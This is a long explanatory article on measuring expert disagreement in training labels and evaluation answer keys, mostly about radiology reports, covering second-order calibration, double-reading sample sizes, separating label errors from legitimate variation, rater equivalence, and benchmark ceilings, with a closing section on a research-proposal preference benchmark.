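| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network that tracks distance from its training data | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

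Training several networks and measuring how much they differ is a popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Here, eight networks gave the same estimate both times, although the actual error nearly tripled. They had presumably all missed the same things.

As with the CheXthought predictions of disagreement, a match between averages proves little, so the researchers also compared estimated and actual errors within groups of photographs with similar estimates. The average gap was 0.009 for the better pair-trained network and 0.039 for the best other method. In the harder version, the gaps were 0.011 and 0.089. Training on pairs didn't reduce accuracy.

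Whole reports are harder because the same opinion can be worded in many ways. Johnson and colleagues imitated this by training a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The model hadn't learned the 2,506th digit. Its confidence was 0.25 for a sentence saying the digit was six and 0.53 for one saying it was even. The second figure is sensible because about half of all digits are even. A rare phrasing has a low probability both before and after the model is shown it, so the ratio of the two largely cancels the effect of wording.

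When the researchers filtered the statements by confidence, the share of false ones was as low as with other common filters, or lower. The method wasn't perfectly calibrated, though. Confidence should never exceed 1, but for a few malformed sentences it exceeded 10,000.

The last experiment resembles an archive in which the radiologists had information that the model lacks. Expert players crossed a frozen lake and always avoided its one unsafe patch, which was visible to the model only half the time. Plain imitation would teach the model to cross at random when the patch was hidden. The pair-trained model, restricted to paths with a confidence near 1, crossed when the patch was visible and walked around the lake when the patch was hidden.

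The same approach might reduce invented comparisons with previous scans. In the earlier example, where 70% of reports mention a previous scan, seeing one mention would raise the probability of another from 0.7 to 1. The confidence would be 0.7, and a developer could block the sentence containing the mention. Nobody appears to have tried this on radiology reports, and both radiologists would need access to the previous scans.

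### How few double-read cases might be enough

A developer doesn't need two readings of every training case. Ahdritz and colleagues start with a model trained on single labels, group cases by its predictions, and use a smaller set of cases with two readings each to measure how often experts agree within each group. Two readings per case are enough to estimate one common measure of ambiguity, the average of 4p(1 − p), because it is twice the rate at which two readers disagree.

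The number of cases needed depends on the question. If the model is missing a detail and radiologists otherwise always agree, ten films would be nearly enough to show it, because ten pairs of undecided radiologists would all agree only about once in 700 tries. To choose a sample size for measuring a mixture of the two, a developer can use the standard error of kappa, which is about 1/√n when the true kappa is zero, or 0.10 for 100 double-read films and 0.05 for 400. If the archive's original readings can serve as the first opinions, 400 second readings would use about 3% of the budget of 12,000.

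A guarantee that holds for any pattern of opinion requires more double-read cases. Ahdritz and colleagues' bound requires about 1,000 per group to get within 0.1 of the true distribution of answer pairs with 95% certainty when there are two possible answers, and about 8,200 when there are ten.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed groups by adding slight random noise to the model's outputs and fitting a smooth curve to the pairs. The curve can then correct both the model's probability and its estimate of how uncertain that probability is. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of double-read cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The paper also proves that no method can do fundamentally better in this setting.

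Two readings per film can't always distinguish one pattern of disagreement from another. In one group of films, 40% of radiologists might report pneumonia on half the films and 80% on the other half. In a second group, 50% might report it on four-fifths of the films and everyone on the rest. Two readers would both report pneumonia on 40% of the films in either group, although only the second group contains films that nobody disputes. Three readers would all report it on 28.8% of the films in the first group and 30% in the second, a difference that only a large study could detect. When Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, estimates of ambiguity kept improving well beyond two labels per photograph.

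The second opinion also has to be independent. Suppose the second reader copies the first report half the time and otherwise reads the film afresh. On films where every radiologist is undecided, the two reports would agree 76% of the time and kappa would be 0.5, so half of the experts' indecision would be wrongly attributed to gaps in what the model has learned. This rules out most ordinary double reading, in which the second radiologist knows the first report. A second reader who lacks the patient's history causes the opposite problem, because the reports then agree less often for reasons unrelated to the film.

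The films should also come from the hospital that will use the model. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in the mix of cases can expose a lot of previously hidden disagreement. If radiologists disagree on 48% of disputed films and on no others, they disagree on 2.4% of all films at a hospital where 5% are disputed, and on 14.4% at one where 30% are.

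### Can a second opinion identify an error?

A second reading alone can't separate a mistake from a defensible opinion. Two radiologists will disagree about a fracture 18% of the time if every radiologist overlooks it 10% of the time, and equally often if one radiologist in ten has a good reason to doubt it. Having the same radiologists reread the image doesn't fully solve the problem, because a careless reader and an undecided one may both change their answers.

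Asking people to judge the reasons for labels provides more information. When the four VariErr annotators reviewed their 1,933 reasons, they accepted 88.6% of their own, and a majority of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. Removing the reasons that annotators retracted reduced the average number of different labels per sentence pair from 1.76 to 1.50, and keeping only those that peers accepted reduced it to 1.28. Errors therefore explain about a third of the labels beyond the first for each pair if we go by annotators' judgments of their own reasons, and nearly two-thirds if we go by their peers' judgments.

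Agreement on the labels rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 after the authors' review and to 0.69 after the peers' review. This is weak evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because removing labels that colleagues reject tends to raise agreement whether or not those labels are wrong.

Annotators and their peers sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same label. One annotator read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and decided that this contradicted the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotator later rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two colleagues accepted it. The label is an error under the rule that Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose, but legitimate variation under a rule based on peers' judgments.

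Peer judgments still help identify labels that annotators later retract. Of the 100 labels with the least peer support, 47 had been retracted by the annotators who gave them, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Counting the votes of 100 crowd workers, who gave no reasons, found 35 retracted labels. GPT-4, which saw the reasons, found 46, and newer models might do better. But annotators stood by more than half of the labels their peers supported least.

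Annotators' verdicts on their own labels also depend on how willing they are to admit a mistake, so a radiologist who never admits one would have no errors by this standard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that the odds of retracting a label varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between sentence pairs. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds, though this figure is rough because there were only four annotators.

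The annotators' handling of ambiguous pairs is better evidence of legitimate variation. Their odds of retracting a label were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones, so they tended to stand by the labels that others were most likely to dispute. Certain annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasoning. According to the paper, this could come from shared training or a shared shortcut, so it doesn't prove that both sides of a dispute are right.

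Collecting reasons is slow. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on labels and reasons and another 15 on judgments. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both tasks. Four models wrote reasons for nearly every possible label, an average of about three per sentence pair compared with the annotators' 1.76. The models scored their own reasons from 0 to 1, and *EVADE* counted a label as an error if all its reasons scored below a cutoff.

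The models gave reasons much lower scores when evaluating them side by side with competing ones. One model's average score fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Filtering out low-scoring reasons generally brought the mix of labels closer to the answers of 100 crowd workers, up to a cutoff of about 0.8. Zuo and colleagues also report that removing the errors the models found improved later training more than removing the errors people found.

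That result is promising for reducing cost, but the test scored models on how well they matched popular opinion, which can be wrong. The result also shows how easily a language model can defend any label, so a plausible paragraph arguing for pneumonia is poor evidence that a radiologist would stand by the diagnosis.

A hospital could apply the human version to its double-read films. If two readers disagreed on 120 of 400 films, both could review the two sets of reasons for those films a month later, with the names removed. Where one reader retracts, the retraction would support the view that disagreement is noise, and a developer could correct the report before training. Where both readers stand by their own report and accept the other's, either report will do. Where each rejects the other's, more readings would show how many colleagues agree with each reader, but the hospital would still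 have to choose whose standard to follow.

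## Whether scoring against one expert's answer measures accuracy

A developer who tests a model against a hospital's archive has to choose whose standard to follow, but usually makes the choice by default. The common test counts how many of the model's answers match the one report on file for each case.

On the 1,000 disputed films, a model that always reports pneumonia matches 60% of the reports. A model that reports pneumonia on a random 60% of the films reproduces the radiologists' split exactly but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the reports. A radiologist drawn at random from the pool would also score 52%. If nothing distinguishes the films, no model's expected score can exceed 60%.

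Other answer keys rank the same models differently. In the last column, 30% of the patients have pneumonia.

| Model | One radiologist's report | Majority of 101 radiologists | Both reports acceptable | Patient's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports pneumonia | 60% | 98% | 100% | 30% |
| Reports it on a random 60% of films | 52% | 60% | 100% | 46% |
| Never reports it | 40% | 2% | 100% | 70% |

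Scoring a model by how often it matches a single report therefore favours one that always gives the most common answer, which is the right behaviour on the noise view. A model scores lower if it reproduces the spread of opinion or gives an acceptable but less common answer. A model that predicts each radiologist's answers could score above 60%, but only if the developer includes the radiologist's identity with each film.

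A model can also score higher than radiologists only because it avoids minority opinions. In the earlier set of 100 films, radiologists split 60:40 on 50 films and agree on the rest. Across all 100, one radiologist matches another on 76% of films on average, while a model that always gives the majority answer matches a radiologist on 80%.

Two models with the same score can also differ widely in accuracy. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one label in ten is wrong. A classifier that is always right scores 90%. A classifier that repeats every wrong label and makes an equal number of mistakes elsewhere also scores 90%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

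### The same findings in a different style

Developers can't count exact matches between whole reports, because two radiologists rarely write the same text. They use automated metrics that compare wording or findings instead. In September 2026, Jeong and colleagues tested how much these metrics depend on the style of the reference. They sorted the differences in style into four kinds:

| Kind | What varies |
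|---|---|
| Organisation | Headings or continuous prose, and which section a finding goes in |
| Completeness | Every normal finding, or only the abnormalities that matter |
| Detail | Exact locations and measurements, or general descriptions such as "mild cardiomegaly" |
| Language | Choice of terms, expressions of doubt, and "no pleural effusion" or "pleura appear normal" |

The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to rewrite each reference in up to 12 ways, changing one habit at a time. They used a separate o3 prompt to check that each new version made the intended change and kept the same diagnosis and implied treatment. If a version failed, o3 tried again, for up to five attempts in total. The researchers skipped changes that would have required inventing facts, such as adding a measurement to a report that had none.

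Thirteen radiologists then checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged that 98.8% kept the clinical meaning, including 9.4% with minor differences that wouldn't affect treatment. In 92.7% of pairs, they rated the new version at least as realistic as the original. This is good evidence that the method works overall, but there were only 40 pairs for each of the 12 changes, so some changes could alter the meaning more often. The radiologists were unanimous about equivalence on only 68.5% of the pairs.

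Jeong and colleagues scored nine report-writing models against the original and rewritten references. One model's report missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly described the lining of the lungs as normal. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to compare findings, gave the report 0.833 against the original reference. It gave the same report 0 against a shorter reference that summarised the normal findings, because it no longer matched the report's normal findings to anything in the reference.

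Rewriting the references can change which model ranks first. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra ranked first and CheXOne third by RadCliQ-v1, the default metric of a public leaderboard. Condensing the normal findings in the references moved CheXOne to first and Libra to second. Across the 12 kinds of rewriting, Libra scored significantly below CheXOne in six, tied with it in four and stayed ahead in two.

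A model scores higher when the references happen to be worded like its reports. On another dataset, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma-4B in 0.7%. When the rewritten references merged separate comments on the heart and the central chest into terms like this one, MedVersa's score rose by 0.07 and MedGemma's fell by 0.13. CRIMSON, which does not count normal findings, was the most stable of the metrics the researchers compared closely.

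Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. A hospital choosing a model for its own use could instead pick references in its own style, since following local conventions may be part of writing a good report. Both remedies deal only with style, because every rewritten version keeps the original radiologist's opinion. Models would still be scored on a disputed film against one opinion that four or six in ten colleagues would not have written.

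### When radiologists do the grading

Radiologists who grade reports can ignore differences in wording, but they also disagree with each other. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to review original reports and drafts from a model called MAIRA-X. Three of them reviewed each of 561 studies without knowing which report was the model's, and were told to disregard style. Of the errors that anyone flagged, more than 80% were flagged by just one of the three reviewers. Agreement on the overall scores was moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

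The radiologists also judged that 15.4% of the original reports needed changes. An ordinary test uses those originals as the references, so a model that copied them exactly would get a perfect score, even on the reports the radiologists wanted to change.

The comparison between the model and the radiologists also depended on how the researchers combined the reviews. In the initial reviews, 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the radiologists' original reports had a critical error. The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case that anyone had flagged as critical and kept only the errors that a majority confirmed. The rates fell to 3.1% and 1.2%. The gap grew only from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, but the model's rate went from about 1.5 times the radiologists' rate to about 2.6 times. Both final rates may be too low, because the senior radiologists couldn't catch critical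 errors in cases that no one had flagged.

In *TransXplainRRG*, Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists grade 100 machine-written reports as posing an immediate risk to patients, a long-term risk, both or neither. The radiologists chose the same category for 55 reports. Chance alone would have produced about 35 matches, so kappa was only 0.30. The paper's finding that 34% of reports posed no risk uses only the first radiologist's grades, and another grader could have produced a very different figure.

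### One rater at a time

When raters disagree, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against the majority vote. The average estimates how often the model would agree with a randomly chosen rater. Scoring against the majority vote exaggerates that agreement, which is why the model that always reports pneumonia scored 98% against panels of 101 but only 60% against single reports.

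Voting can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose every radiologist reports pneumonia on 40 films, and 45% of them report it on each of another 60. A model that always reports pneumonia agrees with a random radiologist on (40 + 27) / 100 = 67% of films, and a model that never does agrees on 33%. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, the first model scores 40% and the second 60%, because the vote treats a 55:45 split the same as a unanimous one.

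Resnick and colleagues' advice applies if a question has no true answer, or if mistakes on obvious cases are worse than mistakes on borderline ones. A hospital might face more blame for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught. Both misses harm the patient equally, so a developer who cares about the patient should score the model against the diagnosis. Resnick and colleagues prove that if the diagnosis is unavailable, no panel size is certain to give the right score, and a panel of three can rank two models wrongly when a single rater would rank them correctly.

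They think this problem is uncommon, partly because a biopsy or follow-up eventually settles many diagnoses in radiology. That seems too optimistic for faint shadows on chest films, since many of these patients may never have another scan. Without one, averaging over radiologists measures how well a model agrees with them, which may differ from its accuracy.

### How many radiologists a model is worth

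An agreement score of 72% is hard to interpret on its own. Resnick and colleagues therefore propose *rater equivalence*, the smallest panel of people whose combined answer would score as well as the model when both are scored against another rater's answers.

Suppose 80% of radiologists would report pneumonia on half the test films, and 20% would on the other half. Two radiologists would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of films. The majority vote of three radiologists would match the more common answer among all radiologists on 89.6% of films, so it would agree with a fourth radiologist on 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 73.8% of films.

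| Radiologists on the panel | Agreement with another radiologist |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 2, choosing at random if they differ | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| 7 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% |

A model that scores 72% falls between a panel of two radiologists (68%) and a panel of three (73.8%). It is (72 − 68) / (73.8 − 68) ≈ 0.7 of the way from two to three, so its rater equivalence is about 2.7. A panel with three readers on 70% of the films and two on the rest would do about as well.

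The result depends on how the panel combines its answers. On the 1,000 disputed films, a panel that takes a majority vote never quite reaches 60%, so a model that always reports pneumonia is equivalent to infinitely many radiologists. A panel that also used the overall rate of 60% would choose pneumonia before anyone read a film, and the same model would be equivalent to zero radiologists. To avoid inflated results, Resnick and colleagues use the data to learn how to predict the next rater's answer from each combination of answers.

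The method also needs several readings of each test film. Comparing a model with panels of up to five readers takes six readings per film, because one has to serve as the reference for scoring. A single label per film is enough to rank two classifiers in the conditions Dorner and Hardt studied. The measure is also based on agreement with other raters, so it can't detect errors that most of them share. A network trained on dermatologists' votes could have a high rater equivalence and still misdiagnose the lesions that most dermatologists misdiagnose.

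### Estimating the best possible score

A developer can also use repeated labels to work out how much a model can still improve. For each case, the lowest possible error against a random rater is one minus the share of the most common answer, which is 0.4 for each disputed film. Averaging this over a test set gives the lowest possible error rate for the whole set. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined how reliable this result is when each case has only a few labels.

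Small panels make experts seem to agree more than they do. Three radiologists all agree on 28% of the disputed films and split two to one on the other 72%. The estimated minimum error therefore averages 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24, so the developer would think a model could score 76%. A model already at the true limit of 60% would seem to have 16 points left to gain.

The available statistical corrections give different answers. Inoshita applied several to GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. Depending on the method, the estimated share of a classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible because it would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible score. The only conclusion that passed the paper's strictest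 checks was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

Even a rough estimate of the highest score that expert disagreement allows can prevent a serious misreading of a model's result. A score of 60% may be the best possible if radiologists are divided, but if the model is missing a detail that they all see, the estimated limit will be close to 100%.

Developers can also score a model's probabilities instead of its top answer. Under cross-entropy, the best probability of pneumonia for the disputed films is 0.6, as in training, and a model that gives 0.98 has a loss of 1.58 instead of 0.673. Scoring probabilities against single references can therefore reward a model for matching the spread of opinion. Developers still need repeated readings to learn that 0.673 is the lowest possible loss. Repeated readings also let them compare the model's probabilities directly with the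 experts' shares, as in the soft-label experiments. If the model writes reports, developers could sample many for each film and count how many mention pneumonia.

### Choosing between research proposals

Some expert judgments can't be checked against an outcome when they are needed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key.

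A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the label, so each pair has a single expert reference, though a carefully selected one.

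The selection mattered because the researchers' initial preferences hardly agreed. Labels from before the discussion matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, labels given with strong confidence matched 68% of the time, but agreement across all confidence levels was 49%, so discussion did not help in general. The final test therefore covers choices on which researchers are unusually likely to agree, and a high score on it wouldn't show that a model can handle more ordinary, disputed choices.

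For the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that people would match the labels 77% of the time. They took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who gave the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. The estimate covers 85 pairs, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about nine points either way. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored no better than chance.

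A model could score higher than the human figure of 77%. If researchers split in the same proportion on every pair, and each label came from a randomly chosen researcher, 77% agreement would mean that about 87% of researchers favoured the more popular proposal (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that always chose that proposal would score about 87%. This estimate is rough because the researchers who set the labels were unusually confident.

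The models' low scores partly reflect plain mistakes. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

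The meaning of a high score is less clear. Baig and colleagues argue that a model able to predict researchers' preferences could replace some of the researchers' feedback. But when models received examples of earlier preferences, they often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. That could improve a model's score without improving its judgment. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* questioned whether people or models had enough time to form a considered opinion, estimating that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. If the researchers were rushed, that may explain some of their disagreement.

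If researchers' preferences are the answer key, a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. A developer could detect this only if someone carried out the proposals and compared the results.
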